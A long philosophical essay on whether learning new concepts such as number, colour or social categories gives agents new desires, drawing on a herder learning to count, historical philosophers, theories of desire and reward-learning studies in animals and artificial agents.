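# Do new concepts give agents new things to want? Number, colour, measures and social concepts

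## What the claim says and how strong it can be

A concept is a mental category that lets an agent group different things together and reason about them when they are absent. People acquire concepts all their lives. A child learns what "seven" means, a decorator learns to tell teal from turquoise, and a newcomer to a country learns what people there count as a debt or an insult. Each can then do things they couldn't do before. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether people who learn new concepts also come to want new things, or only get better at pursuing what they already wanted.

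The claim that "new concepts give people new things to want" can mean at least four different things. Almost nobody would dispute the weakest reading. On the strongest, teaching someone a concept can give them something new to care about for its own sake, which is much harder to believe and to show.

### Concepts, discrimination and desire

Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, describes concepts as elements that a thinker can recombine in deliberate thought. Someone who has the concepts of a bird and of flying can think that birds fly even when no bird is in sight. Many theorists make free recombination a condition of having a concept. On this view, anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce must also be able to think that Bryce loves Anji.

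Discrimination means responding differently to two stimuli, and animals, infants and adults can all do it without a concept of either. English speakers hear "rice" and "lice" as different words, but Shea points out that hearing the sound /r/ does not require any representation of /r/ that the hearer could use in deliberate thought. *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* (Allen and Hauser, 1991) illustrates the difference between discriminating and having a concept with a car part, the distributor. A person can learn to sort distributors from other engine parts purely by their shape, and so recognise distributors without recognising them *as* distributors. Somebody who knows what a distributor does could also accept one of an unfamiliar shape, and might reject a look-alike.

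Theorists also disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. The usual view in cognitive science is that it is a mental representation; some philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), take it to be an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw inferences about cats. The difference hardly matters here, because both accounts require more than discrimination. How much more is less clear. Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, contrasts two philosophers' answers. Donald Davidson held that a creature without language has no beliefs, and that telling cats from other things is not enough to have the concept of a cat. Colin Allen was less demanding. He thought it reasonable to credit an organism with a concept if it can sort some Xs from non-Xs, notice some of its own sorting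 mistakes, and learn from them to sort better. Allen's criteria have the advantage of being testable in infants or monkeys.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) introduces desire through the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel the urge for one until she gets it, enjoy the thought of it, and find her mind returning to it. Theorists disagree about which of these effects is essential. On the most widely held theory, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Rival theories define desire in terms of pleasure, the appearance of goodness, attention, or a kind of learning from reward, and some define it by all of these effects together.

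An instrumental desire is a desire for something because it leads to something else one wants. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, a person wants an espresso, believes that the best place to get one is the espresso bar on Main Street, and so comes to want to go there. If they stopped wanting an espresso, they would stop wanting to go. A final desire (also called intrinsic or ultimate) is a desire for something for its own sake, as when Ben, a sports fan, simply wants the Columbus Blue Jackets to win. Some desires must be final, because otherwise the chain of desires would be circular or endless. A desire can be both instrumental and final, as when a father wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he loses sleep when the child is in trouble.

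### A herder learns to count

Suppose a herder learns to count for the first time. Each evening he can now check that all 40 of his sheep came home. He already wanted them home, so counting has given him a new means, and his aims need not have changed. Evidence for this would be that he notices a missing sheep sooner than he used to, while caring about the same thing as before. His being happy to swap counting for any other method that worked as well, such as taking a pebble from a bag for each sheep that comes through the gate, would also support it. Evidence against it would be that he loses as many sheep as ever, or that he loses fewer only because the lesson got him to stand at the gate for longer. Finding that he has a new means is no evidence against the stronger forms of the claim, since the same lesson might also give him a new aim.

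He can also now think of owning exactly 100 sheep. This is a new possible goal, and it remains one even if he finds the idea silly. The evidence for it is that he understands a neighbour who suggests it, can work out that he is 60 short, and knows that 99 would not do. If concepts recombine freely, this form of the claim comes almost for nothing: a herder with the concepts of a hundred, of a sheep and of owning can put the three together. But it can still fail. Suppose his barn has exactly 100 stalls and he had always dreamed of filling every one of them. Then he could already aim at the very same state of affairs, and counting only gave him another description of it. (Philosophers who hold that nobody can want what they cannot conceive would add that a new possible goal must come before any new want.)

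Next, he starts working towards 100, which is a new want. He keeps ewe lambs that he would once have sold, refuses a good offer when he has 97, and is annoyed to be stuck at 99. A growing herd is weak evidence by itself, because everybody's herd grows after a run of wet springs. A better comparison is a neighbour with the same grass and the same market who never learned to count. If the neighbour's herd grows at the same rate and passes 100 without anyone caring, while the herder works hardest just below 100 and eases off once he gets there, then counting has probably changed what he pursues. If the two herds look alike, or if the herder understands the goal but never acts on it even when he would give up little by doing so, that is evidence that counting hasn't changed what he pursues.

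The case is more awkward if he always wanted "a big herd" and 100 is just what he now takes a big herd to be. This is specification, which means making a vague existing aim definite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire calls the resulting want a "realizer" desire, a desire for something that would count as an instance of what one already wants. Holding back from yelling at a noisy drunk under the window can be a way of being civil, as opposed to a means of becoming civil later. In the same way, owning 100 sheep would be one way of having a big herd. It seems fair to call this a new want, since 95 sheep would once have contented him and no longer do. But it is new only in a weak sense, because it still depends on his old wish for a big herd.

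Finally, he finds out that the pasture would give him more milk with 80 sheep than with 100, and he keeps 100 anyway. This looks like a new final end, because he wants the hundred for its own sake and not to satisfy an older want. The case is stronger if he also keeps them when no buyer pays extra for a round hundred and no neighbour thinks more of him for it. It is much weaker if he sells 20 the day after he hears about the milk. The philosopher Agnes Callard makes a similar distinction in conversation with Robin Hanson on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting. In her view, a person who tries to learn to enjoy exercise so that she will exercise more and be healthier is fulfilling an old value, health, in a better way, and is not trying to acquire a new intrinsic value.

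"Without support from any older want", however, can mean either that no older want sustains the new one now or that the new one didn't come from an older want. The herder may have first wanted 100 sheep because he thought they would give more milk, then kept wanting 100 after that reason no longer applied. His desire would now be final, even though it came from an older want. People who argue that all new wants derive from old ones sometimes mean that old wants sustain them and sometimes that old wants gave rise to them. If the herder keeps 100 sheep at a loss of milk, that is evidence only about what sustains his desire now.

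### Why watching him is not enough

An agent who does nothing to get something may still want it. Suppose the herder has learned to count and can think of owning 100 sheep, but still has 40. He may have no interest in owning 100, in which case he has only a new possible goal. Or he may want 100 badly but have no grass for them. The size of his flock doesn't show which is true. In the encyclopedia entry on desire, Janet craves a yellow mango but has run out and isn't willing to go shopping. She still wants one, because she would get one if it were more convenient. Desires can also stay dormant for months or be outweighed by stronger ones.

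Action does not prove desire either. The philosopher Dennis Stampe pointed out that a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault may become disposed to serve that way without wanting to double fault. Similarly, the herder could end up with 100 sheep only because that is how many fit in the barn.

The obvious remedy is to change the herder's circumstances, for example by offering him cheap grazing or a few free ewes, and see whether he acts. One can also ask him, or notice whether he keeps bringing the subject up. Even so, the answer depends partly on one's theory of desire. If he is delighted by the thought of a hundred sheep but would never do anything to get them, he wants them on a pleasure-based theory and merely wishes for them on an action-based one. Minds less familiar than a herder's are harder to judge. In *Human wanting*, an essay about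 artificial minds, tsvibt (2023) warns that an observer who concludes from some behaviour that "this mind wants such and such" may go on to draw inferences that would hold for a human but not for the mind in question. The essay also lists signs of wanting something in a deep sense. These signs, which take years to observe, include a person's willingness to stand up for it in a conflict, and to keep doing so as they learn and change.

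Telling a new want from a new final end is harder still. A herder who wants 100 sheep for their milk and a herder who wants to have 100 sheep for its own sake keep the same lambs and refuse the same offers. Psychologists who study whether people ever help others for the others' own sake face the same problem, and they usually try to solve it by removing the further reason and seeing whether the behaviour continues. If somebody helps a suffering stranger only to end her own distress at the sight, she should stop helping once she can leave. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism explains, the test works only if she believes that leaving will end her distress. If she expects the memory to keep troubling her, helping still serves her own comfort.

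The herder's milk is one such further reason, and taking it away leaves others in place. He may believe that people trust a man with a hundred sheep, or doubt the sums about the milk, or not have got round to selling. Some of these are easy to check. If a storm kills 20 of the sheep and he builds the flock back up to 100, inertia was not the explanation. But no test can rule out that he keeps a hundred because he likes having a hundred. Psychological hedonists, who hold that pleasure is the only thing anybody finally wants, would say that he keeps the extra sheep for that pleasure. On their theory no concept could add a final end, and nothing the herder does with his sheep would change their minds.

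The test can mislead in the opposite direction too. If he does sell 20 sheep when he hears about the milk, he may still have wanted the hundred for its own sake but wanted even more to feed his children. So one can reasonably hope for a pattern over many changes of circumstance, in which he keeps pursuing 100 as one outside reason after another drops away, and stops only when continuing would mean giving up a lot.

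### Two views, and a complication

Those who think that concepts shape desires can point out that many concepts do more than sort things. Shea notes that some concepts come with a sense of awe, or prompt a negative evaluation of whoever falls under them, and that the thinker can store this response with the concept. A person who learns such a concept seems to acquire an attraction or aversion along with it. Those who hold this view can also point out that people acquire final desires that nobody is born with. Ben wants the Blue Jackets to win, for example, and it is hard to see how he could have had this desire without a concept of the team.

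Those who think that concepts only enable action can explain simply how new wants arise. Someone already wants one thing, comes to believe that another thing would lead to it or be an instance of it, and so comes to want that as well. Concepts affect what people want through such beliefs. This account explains more easily than the shaping view why people who learn the same concept respond to it differently. A tax collector, a bored schoolboy and a herder can all learn what a hundred is, but only the herder starts keeping lambs, and the natural explanation is that he already wanted sheep. A defender of the shaping view can correctly reply that a concept may be necessary for a new want without being sufficient for it, but this leaves open how much the concept contributes.

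Both the enabling view and the shaping view hold that new concepts can provide new means, and both are compatible with new possible goals. The essayist tsvibt, in *Does novel understanding imply novel agency values* (2022), holds that a change in a mind's concepts changes the space of values it could have, but leaves it unclear whether its actual values must change. Even a new want is compatible with the enabling view, as long as an older want supports it. Showing that the herder works towards 100 because he learned to count therefore refutes neither view. The views differ on what happens when the older wants disappear. On the enabling view he should stop pursuing 100, while on the shaping view he will sometimes continue.

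Wants may also lead people to concepts. Somebody moving house starts thinking in terms of "things to sell at a garage sale", a category that Shea uses to illustrate concepts put together for an occasion. The wish to clear the house clearly doesn't come from the category. Much the same could be true of more durable concepts. The herder may have learned to count because he cared about his flock, or because he already wanted a bigger one. If people who have a concept also tend to want the things it picks out, the concept could have produced the want, the want could have led them to the concept, or something else, such as growing up among herders, could have given them both.

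It helps to know whether the concept or the desire came first, though a person can have a desire for years before anyone sees a sign of it. Better evidence would come from people who acquired the concept without seeking it, such as children whose school teaches everyone to count, whether or not they own sheep. A desire can also lead someone to learn a concept, which then gives him a new desire. The herder might learn to count because he wants to keep his 40 sheep safe, and only then begin to want 100.

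## Whether one can want what one has no concept of

Before he learned to count, the herder could not have wanted exactly 100 sheep, it seems, because he had no way of thinking of a hundred. Many philosophers would accept a general version of this:

1. To want something, an agent must represent it, that is, have a state of mind that is about it.
2. An agent can represent some things only by using a particular concept.
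3. So an agent who lacks that concept cannot want those things.

Jennifer Hawkins, in *Desiring the Bad Under the Guise of the Good*, gives an example with two sisters from a children's book. Gloria, a toddler who can hardly speak, wants plenty of things. But she has no idea what a detective is, so she cannot want to be the world's best girl detective, as her older sister Frances might. Hawkins treats this as common sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire, most theories likewise take desires to be for conceivable states of affairs. On these theories, to want tea is to want to drink some tea.

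An agent can want something it has no single concept for, if it can put the thought together from concepts it already has. In a year or two Gloria may understand people, secrets and finding things out, and may want to be somebody who finds out secrets, without having met the word "detective". A herder who can't count might still want a sheep for every notch on his grandfather's stick, and the stick might have 100 notches. The argument therefore applies only to things an agent can't think of using any combination of its concepts.

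### From the scholastics to Rousseau

The scholastics, the philosophers of the medieval universities, had a maxim for this idea, *nihil volitum nisi praecognitum*, roughly "nobody wills what they have not first known". They meant "known" broadly. According to *Sensible and Rational Appetites*, a short account of scholastic psychology, they applied the maxim both to the will, which follows an abstract good, and to the appetite for concrete things that the senses present as good. A dog that smells meat and goes after it satisfies the maxim without having any concept of meat. The maxim therefore supports the premise that wanting involves representing, but not the claim that any particular want requires a concept.

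Thomas Aquinas defended the same idea in an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, *Whether knowledge is a cause of love?* He argued that people love things because they are good, but that a good can attract someone only "as apprehended", and he cited Augustine's view that nobody can love what he does not know. He considered the objection that love exists in all things, including things that know nothing. He replied that this natural love depends on the knowledge of the creator who gave those things their nature. This reply saves the maxim from exceptions but weakens it considerably, because a creature can now tend towards something that it does not represent at all.

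In *A Dissertation On the Origin and Foundation of The Inequality of Mankind* (1754), Rousseau wrote that we can desire or fear a thing only from the idea we have of it "or from the simple impulse of nature". The French original, *Discours sur l'origine et les fondemens de l'inégalité parmi les hommes*, has the same two halves, "sur les idées qu'on en peut avoir" and "par la simple impulsion de la nature". Literally, the French refers to the ideas one *can* have of things, which makes the dependence on the agent's capacities a little more explicit. Quoting only the half about ideas turns the sentence into a claim about all desire, which Rousseau did not make.

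Rousseau thought that the impulse of nature accounted for everything people wanted in the state of nature, his imagined condition of humanity before society. They wanted food, a mate and sleep, and they feared pain and hunger. In his view they didn't fear death, because no animal can know what it is to die. On this view, an animal that runs from a wolf avoids death, but it does so out of fear of something else, and only creatures who have learned what death is can fear it. This applies the argument from representation to an aversion, and it is a better example than most, since it is hard to see how anyone could represent being dead by smell or sight.

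Rousseau's "ideas" are not quite concepts either. He held that every animal has ideas, since it has senses. He thought that a monkey going from one nut to another has no general idea of nuts, and that the sight of one nut brings back the sensations it got from the other. General ideas, which he thought required words, are closer to what most theorists now mean by concepts.

The English translation makes Rousseau sound more committed than he was to the idea that knowledge creates new wants. It says natural man lacks "the knowledge which is needful to make him want more". In the French, he lacks the knowledge he would need to want *more knowledge*, so the remark is about curiosity. Rousseau did believe that the passions develop as knowledge does, but he also believed that people seek knowledge only because they wish to enjoy things, which puts desire first. He offered all this as hypothetical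 reasoning, not history, so it is not evidence of what early humans wanted.

### What the theories of desire require

Whether wanting involves representing depends on what wanting is. On the simplest action-based theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. An organism can have such a disposition without representing anything, so if this theory is right, the argument fails at the first step. But the theory also implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. On the most widely held theory, which avoids this implication, to want something is to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. An agent with beliefs about a thing must represent it, but whether it also needs a concept of the thing depends on what having a belief requires. If Davidson is right that beliefs require language, then on this theory creatures without language want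 nothing.

Some philosophers think that being disposed to do something isn't enough for wanting to do it, even when combined with the right beliefs. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, describe Warren Quinn's case of a person who is disposed to switch on every radio she comes across. She doesn't enjoy it and sees nothing good in it, not even as a way of listening to music. She presumably knows how to switch on a radio, so she has the right beliefs, but Quinn's intuition was that she doesn't want to do it. Those who share the intuition conclude that wanting something involves seeing some good in it.

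If wanting something means *believing* it to be good, then wanting requires two concepts, one of the thing and one of goodness. This is the most demanding of the theories, and rats seem to be a counterexample, since they seem to want to get away from cats but hardly seem to judge anything good. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold instead that a desire is an appearance of goodness, more like a perception than a belief. Hawkins doubts that this helps by itself. Philosophers generally suppose that seeing a chocolate bar in a lunchbox requires the same concepts as believing that it is there, so seeing something as good would still require the concept of good. Gloria clearly has desires, but it is much less clear that she has that concept. This objection comes from David Velleman, who adds that adults presumably teach children what "good" means by training desires the children already have.

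To avoid this problem, Hawkins proposes a simpler kind of content. She borrows the model from José Luis Bermúdez, who discusses experiments in which infants look surprised when one solid object seems to pass through another. Bermúdez credits them with a "proto-conceptual" grasp of objects, because they have the right expectations but cannot reflect on whether those expectations are correct. Hawkins suggests that small children similarly start to feel that some of their own responses fit the things they respond to, well before they can judge anything good. This is a hypothesis, and she says her reasons for thinking desire comes before the concept of good are theoretical, not experimental. If she is right, a child who wants an object must be able to pick it out, but doesn't need the concept of goodness.

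On pleasure-based theories, whether someone can want a thing she has no concept of depends on the thing. These theories hold that to want something to be so is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming so. A baby with no concept of warmth can want her bath to be warm, because it can still seem warm to her. But someone can't want to be treasurer of the chess club unless she understands roughly what a treasurer is, because otherwise it can't seem to her that she is one.

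On T. M. Scanlon's attention-based account, people desire something if the thought of it keeps occurring to them in a favourable light, so that they keep noticing considerations in its favour. They need to be able to think of the thing, but perhaps not to classify anything as a reason. A hungry child can be unable to ignore the smell of bread without thinking of the smell as a reason to eat. Scanlon offered this only as one sufficient condition for desire, so it doesn't rule out wanting something without such thoughts.

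Timothy Schroeder's learning-based theory makes representation part of the definition. An organism wants something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning, the unconscious kind in which outcomes better or worse than expected change later behaviour. But the representation can be quite primitive. An animal that expects a banana and registers that it did not get one has what it needs, whether or not it can think about bananas at other times. (How such value comes to attach to one representation and not another is a question about the agent's whole model of the world.)

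Only the crudest theory clearly rejects the premise that wanting involves representing. But few of the theories require a full concept for every want, and most allow that an agent can want something it represents by sense alone.

### Hunger and thirst

A hungry newborn is the obvious counterexample to the claim that wanting something requires a concept of it. The newborn seems to want milk, but it has no concept of milk or of anything else. Hawkins notes that even the most permissive accounts date the first concepts to three months of age or later.

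One could save the argument by denying that the newborn wants anything, as Hawkins does. Newborns can tell sounds apart and prefer their mother's voice, but in her view they don't yet perceive a world of objects, so they have only drives and reflexes that adults loosely call desires. She does not say the same of Gloria, and she takes no position on whether thirst is a desire or just something that often comes with one.

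"Drive" could become a name for any want that doesn't fit the argument. In *The Object of Desire*, Platts offers a way of telling drives from other wants. He starts from the myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill forever. In Richard Taylor's version, the gods relent and implant a substance in Sisyphus that makes him want to roll stones. Platts replies that the substance gives him a drive, of the sort a sea slug has, and compares him with a Sisyphus who rolls stones to appease the gods. That Sisyphus would stop if he came to believe that the gods were dead. He would try other ways of appeasing them if he thought of any, and might pause to test whether the rolling was working. To explain all this, one has to credit him with concepts such as punishment. Taylor's Sisyphus only rolls stones, so one can explain what he does without crediting him with such concepts.

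This test is useful because it depends on behaviour. A newborn that turns to suck at whatever touches its cheek seems to be acting on a drive. But an animal that finds its usual path to water blocked and takes another is doing a little of what the second Sisyphus does. Platts cites Jon Elster's claim that animals wait for a better opportunity, or take a loss now for a gain later, only in "highly specific" situations, while humans can do so in situations that are new to them. He leaves open the empirical question of whether some animals can do the same. If they can, their hunger is more than a drive, and the counterexample stands again.

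A better reply is to grant that hungry animals want food but deny that an agent needs a concept to represent food. The encyclopedia entry on desire notes that there is a fact about what would satisfy an owl that wants a vole, most likely eating it soon rather than just possessing it or eating it someday. Some theorists conclude that the owl's desire is for a state of affairs, but this doesn't show that the owl can think about possession or about someday. The owl can want to eat this vole without being able to want to eat more voles this winter than last. The argument then survives, but it no longer covers basic wants, a concession much like Rousseau's.

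### Wanting a thing without knowing what it is

A toddler reaches for a barometer on the wall and screams when her father moves it out of reach. She wants the barometer but has no concept of a barometer, so the argument's conclusion seems false.

A defender can answer that what she wants is the shiny round thing. A brass clock would please her just as much, and she wouldn't mind if the barometer stopped responding to the weather. This seems right, but it means that the conclusion was badly worded. An agent without the concept *can* want the thing. What she can't do is want it as a thing of that kind. (Goals that exist only under rules, such as checkmate, are harder to want in the toddler's way, because without the rules there is nothing there to reach for.)

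Platts describes a visitor to a foreign community who joins in with its rituals, such as polishing the car on a Sunday morning, in order to understand them. After a while he wants to take part for reasons unrelated to his research, though he cannot yet say what is good about it. Elizabeth Anscombe had called it "fair nonsense" to claim that one merely happens to want something and need not characterise it as desirable in any way. Platts thinks the visitor nevertheless has a real desire, even though the visitor is now as puzzled by himself as by his hosts. He also thinks many people are in the same position with many of their own desires.

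The visitor knows what polishing a car is, so he is not a counterexample to the argument. But if Platts is right, a person can want a thing without a concept of what makes it worth having. The case also suggests a rival explanation for many apparent effects of concepts. The visitor acquired his desire by joining in, before he had the concept that would explain it. People often learn a concept and take up a practice at the same time, as children do when they learn what a birthday is by having one. In such cases the practice, rather than the concept, might be producing the new wants.

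### Wanting whatever would help

Suppose a woman in 1900 has an infected wound and wants whatever would cure it. Penicillin would, but nobody will discover it for another 28 years. Does she want penicillin? She wants something she has no concept of and isn't pointing at.

Aquinas dealt with a similar puzzle. To have a science, such as rhetoric, is to know it, so people who seek one seem to be seeking what they don't know. He answered that they already know something about it, whether in a general way, through one of its effects, or from hearing others praise it. Before knowing any rhetoric, a person can love it for enabling people to persuade others. He thought this also explains how people can love a thing more than they know it, as in the love of God. Someone can therefore have a strong desire for a thing they can conceive of only roughly.

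The sick woman's desire works in the same way. She uses the concepts of a cure and of her wound to specify something by what it would do, leaving open what it is. So placeholder desires still depend on other concepts, which have to be good enough to specify the missing thing. Something similar may allow people to aspire to a value they do not yet grasp, though it is less clear what the placeholder would be in that case.

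A placeholder guides action much less than a concept does. The woman can try remedies and notice whether the wound heals, but she cannot ask a chemist for penicillin or reject a fake before taking it. If she had lived to learn of the drug, she would have come to want it as penicillin. That would be a new want in a weak sense, since it would only specify what would satisfy a want she already had.

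A vague desire for "whatever is good" can't explain why a herder who longs for a hundred sheep keeps his lambs, because a herder who finds that goal silly could have the same desire. So even if everybody has this placeholder desire, it doesn't follow that no concept ever brings a wholly new want.

### What a concept adds

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe argued that actions are intentional only under some descriptions. If a man is sawing a plank and doesn't know that it belongs to Smith, he is intentionally sawing a plank but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank, even though both descriptions apply to the same action. He can't act under a description that he has no way of grasping.

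The same goes for the herder with 100 stalls in his barn. If he filled them before he could count, he filled the barn intentionally but didn't intentionally acquire a hundred sheep. Once he can count, he can fill it because he wants a full barn or because he wants a hundred sheep. While the barn has 100 stalls, no one watching could tell which he wants. If a stall collapses, he can sell a sheep and be content if he wants a full barn, but he has to build another stall if he wants a hundred sheep.

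So the concept lets an agent aim at something as a thing of that kind. This affects which substitutes the agent will accept, when it will stop, and what counts as failure. These are differences in what an agent can pursue, even where it could already want the same object or produce the same result.

To want something as a thing of a certain kind, an agent has to represent it as being of that kind. For some kinds, such as detectives, death and exactly 100 sheep, the agent can do this only with the concept, or with other concepts that add up to it. An agent who has neither cannot want the thing in that way, so learning the concept gives the agent a new possible goal. But an agent can want warmth, food or the shiny thing on the wall without having concepts of them, and learning those concepts gives the agent at most a new way of describing what it could already want.

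The argument is strongest for wants that people derive from older wants, because they do this by reasoning, and nobody can reason about what they cannot represent. The exceptions are mostly final desires that may be innate, such as those for nourishment and gentle touch. This fits the enabling view quite well. But some final desires also depend on concepts, such as Ben's desire for the Blue Jackets to win.

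The argument does not show that having a concept leads to having a want. Frances knows what a detective is and may have no wish to be one. Rousseau combined the two when he listed the knowledge of death "and its terrors" as a single acquisition. The argument shows at most that nobody could fear death as death before knowing what it was. It is a separate claim that people come to fear death once they learn what it is, and that may be true only because they already wanted to avoid pain or to go on living with the people they love.

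## How a new distinction enters an agent's preferences

If Frances does come to want to be a detective, being one must have gained some value for her, either when she learned the concept or later. Researchers who study how people, animals and machines learn from reward can describe how that could happen in terms of the situations an agent tells apart and how much it values each one.

### States, rewards and values

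An agent's state space is the set of situations it distinguishes in its model of the world. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines two friends playing tic-tac-toe. The experienced player might distinguish moments in the match only by the board and the overall score, while the novice might distinguish them by whether her opponent winces. Because their state spaces differ, the two may choose differently even if their minds are otherwise alike.

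The novice who responds to a wince may only be telling it apart from other expressions, without having a concept for it. Learning a concept is another way to get a finer state space, and it may be the only way when the situations are distant or imaginary, such as owning exactly 100 sheep.

A value function gives each state a number for how good it is, counting everything the agent expects to follow from it. Reward is what the agent gets at the time. Aronowitz notes that ordering an ice cream brings little reward because one still has to wait for it. Ordering has a high value, though, because it leads to eating the ice cream. The difference between value and reward corresponds loosely to the difference between instrumental and final desires. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) counts an outcome as an end only if the agent attaches a reward to that outcome itself. For someone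 who wants chocolate from the fridge, the chocolate might have a reward of 10 and the fridge a reward of zero.

An agent can rank only the outcomes it tells apart. It can rank n outcomes from best to worst, without ties, in n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways. Two outcomes allow 2 rankings, three allow 6, and four allow 24. A single new distinction can therefore make many new preferences possible. But the agent will have only one of these rankings at a time, and we can't tell which one from the number of possible rankings.

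### Red fruit and green fruit

Suppose an animal lives on fruit and roots. As food, a red fruit is worth 10 to it, a green fruit 2 and a root 5. Each day it finds one fruit, which is equally likely to be red or green, and it can eat either that fruit or a root. Roots are always available.

If the animal can't tell the colours apart, it expects any fruit to be worth 6, the average of 10 and 2. A root is worth 5, so the animal always eats the fruit and gets 6 a day on average. If it learns to tell red from green, it eats the red fruit on days when it finds one and a root on the other days, which raises its average to 7.5, the average of 10 and 5.

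Four of the six possible rankings of red fruit, green fruit and roots put both colours of fruit above the root or both below it. An animal that sees only "fruit" can already act on any of those four when it chooses between one fruit and one root. The animal gains from telling the colours apart only because its new ranking puts the root between them. If a green fruit had been worth 6, learning to tell the colours apart would not have changed what the animal ate.

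The animal now pursues red fruit. It may climb higher for a red one and walk past a green one at its feet. This want is new, but the animal's final end is still food, so it should lose interest if it learns that red fruit has lost its food value. The enabling view explains this kind of case well, since an old want and a new distinction are enough to produce the new behaviour.

Owning one fruit of each colour is a different sort of goal. The animal that sees only "fruit" could not even state it. If it picked up two fruits at random it would own one of each colour half the time, but it couldn't tell when it had succeeded. The animal that sees colours can aim at the pair, yet its interest in food gives it no reason to. Two red fruits are worth 20 and a mixed pair is worth 12. An animal that swapped a red fruit for a green one to complete the pair would be giving up 8 units of food, and something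 other than the food values in the example would have to explain why. (With a real animal, one would first check whether green fruit contains a vitamin it is short of.)

### Value from older categories and familiar parts

The simplest way for a new category to acquire value is to inherit it from an older one. An animal that has just learned to tell red from green, but hasn't yet noticed which is better, can start by treating both as worth 6. It can then correct each estimate as it eats. A standard formula for such learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which Rigoli discusses as a model of how animals learn to value signals of food, is

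new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

where α is the learning rate, a number that controls how far one experience moves the estimate. If α is 0.5, the first red fruit raises the value of red from 6 to 8 and the next raises it to 9. The first green fruit lowers the value of green from 6 to 4. That is already less than a root, so an animal that always picks whatever looks best will never eat a green fruit again, and never discover that green fruit is really worth 2. It ends up with the right preference and the wrong estimate.

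Inheritance gives a new category some value at once, but it can't make the agent prefer one half of the old category to the other. That takes experience, or some other belief about the difference. (Translating a whole set of values into a new vocabulary is harder, since the new categories may cut across the old ones.)

A new category can also get its value from familiar parts. In a 2022 series of essays on brain-like artificial intelligence, Steven Byrnes argues that people can like football only because football is a concept in their model of the world. They might find a nameless pattern rewarding when they come across it, but they cannot like it beforehand or plan to bring it about. A reader replied that deliberation can extend what a person values. For example, someone who has never heard of football but has played another sport can imagine a new game and form an opinion of it. The reader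 was unsure how many basic concepts this would require, or whether that question has a definite answer.

The reader's point limits Byrnes's claim without refuting it. The imagined game is new, but the person is already familiar with running, scoring and having teammates, and can base an opinion on those. Such an opinion may be badly wrong. For example, a child who likes fizzy drinks and milk may expect to like fizzy milk, then find that she dislikes it.

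The herder values sheep, so he can work out that 100 sheep would be better than 97. By the same reasoning, 101 would be better still if he has the grass. Composition, which here combines the value of a sheep with the concept of a hundred, therefore gives him no reason to care more about 100 than about 99 or 101. If he does, the extra value has come from somewhere else.

In 2020, Cédric Colas and colleagues presented a system that uses language to compose its own goals. Davidson and colleagues have since described human goals as programs that produce reward. On this approach, a goal is roughly a rule for scoring outcomes, and someone can make a new goal by rearranging the parts of old ones. The herder's rule might give one point for a flock of exactly 100 and none for a flock of any other size. Writing such a rule gives him a new possible goal, but it doesn't explain why he would care about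 the score.

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, point out that artificial agents with self-set goals are usually still maximising a reward, even if they generate part of it themselves. Whatever new goals such an agent composes therefore serve a motive that its designers gave it. Zhou and colleagues propose rewarding an agent for the state of its own knowledge instead. The reward would be the highest achievable value of

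H(Z′ | Z) − H(Z′ | Z, ω)

where Z is the agent's present library of concepts and skills, ω is a series of changes to it, and Z′ is the library that results. The term on the left is larger the more varied the libraries the agent could reach. The term on the right is larger the less predictable the results of its changes. In their example, an agent that learns melodies has separate routines for going up and down in pitch. It notices that both are cases of moving in some direction, and replaces them with one more general routine. This is a proposal and not an experimental result, but an agent of this kind would have a use for new concepts before it wanted any of the things they let it think of. People may be a little like this too. Rigoli cites evidence that very young children seek out novelty and surprise even when they gain nothing else by it, so a child might learn to count out of curiosity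 and find things to want afterwards.

### Association with reward

Something an animal repeatedly encounters alongside food or pain can acquire a value of its own. Rigoli reviews evidence for this from experiments in which researchers show rats a visual cue and then give them food. When the rats later get a lever that produces the cue but no food, they press it repeatedly. This doesn't yet show that they want the cue for its own sake, because they may be hoping for food.

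Parkinson and colleagues tested this in 2005. After the rats had learned that the cue came before sugar water, the researchers gave them the sugar water together with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick. The rats still pressed a lever to get the cue, though they should have had no reason to if they wanted it only as a sign of sugar water. The lever was introduced after the sickness, so the rats were not continuing an old habit of pressing it. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself.

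The experiment is the closest animal equivalent to taking away the herder's milk and finding that he still keeps 100 sheep. The rats became interested in the cue because they wanted sugar water, but their interest in the cue no longer depended on wanting sugar water. This suggests, contrary to the enabling view, that a want can persist without the older want that produced it.

Some evidence points the other way. In a 1980 study by Robert Rescorla, rats learned that a visual cue came before food, and then that a tone came before the visual cue. After he made the food unattractive, they stopped responding to the visual cue but still responded to the tone. So the visual cue's effect depended partly on the food being attractive. The results may differ because the study measured the rats' automatic responses rather than what they would work for. Rigoli also notes that animals stop working for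 such cues after encountering them many times without food.

A defender of the enabling view could say that the rats' estimate was just out of date. The usual explanation is that rats store a value with the cue itself instead of working it out from the value of food each time, so the stored value can easily survive a change that should have altered it. Rats can make a similar mistake about food. In a 1992 study by Bernard Balleine, rats that had eaten a certain food only when hungry pressed a lever for it just as often when they were full, as long as the lever delivered nothing. Once it delivered food again, they soon gave up. They had to taste the food while full to learn that they didn't want it. We can't ask a rat whether it still thinks the cue is useful, but we can ask a person. A herder who says that 100 sheep bring him no benefit, and has known it for ten years, is harder to dismiss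 as having forgotten to update.

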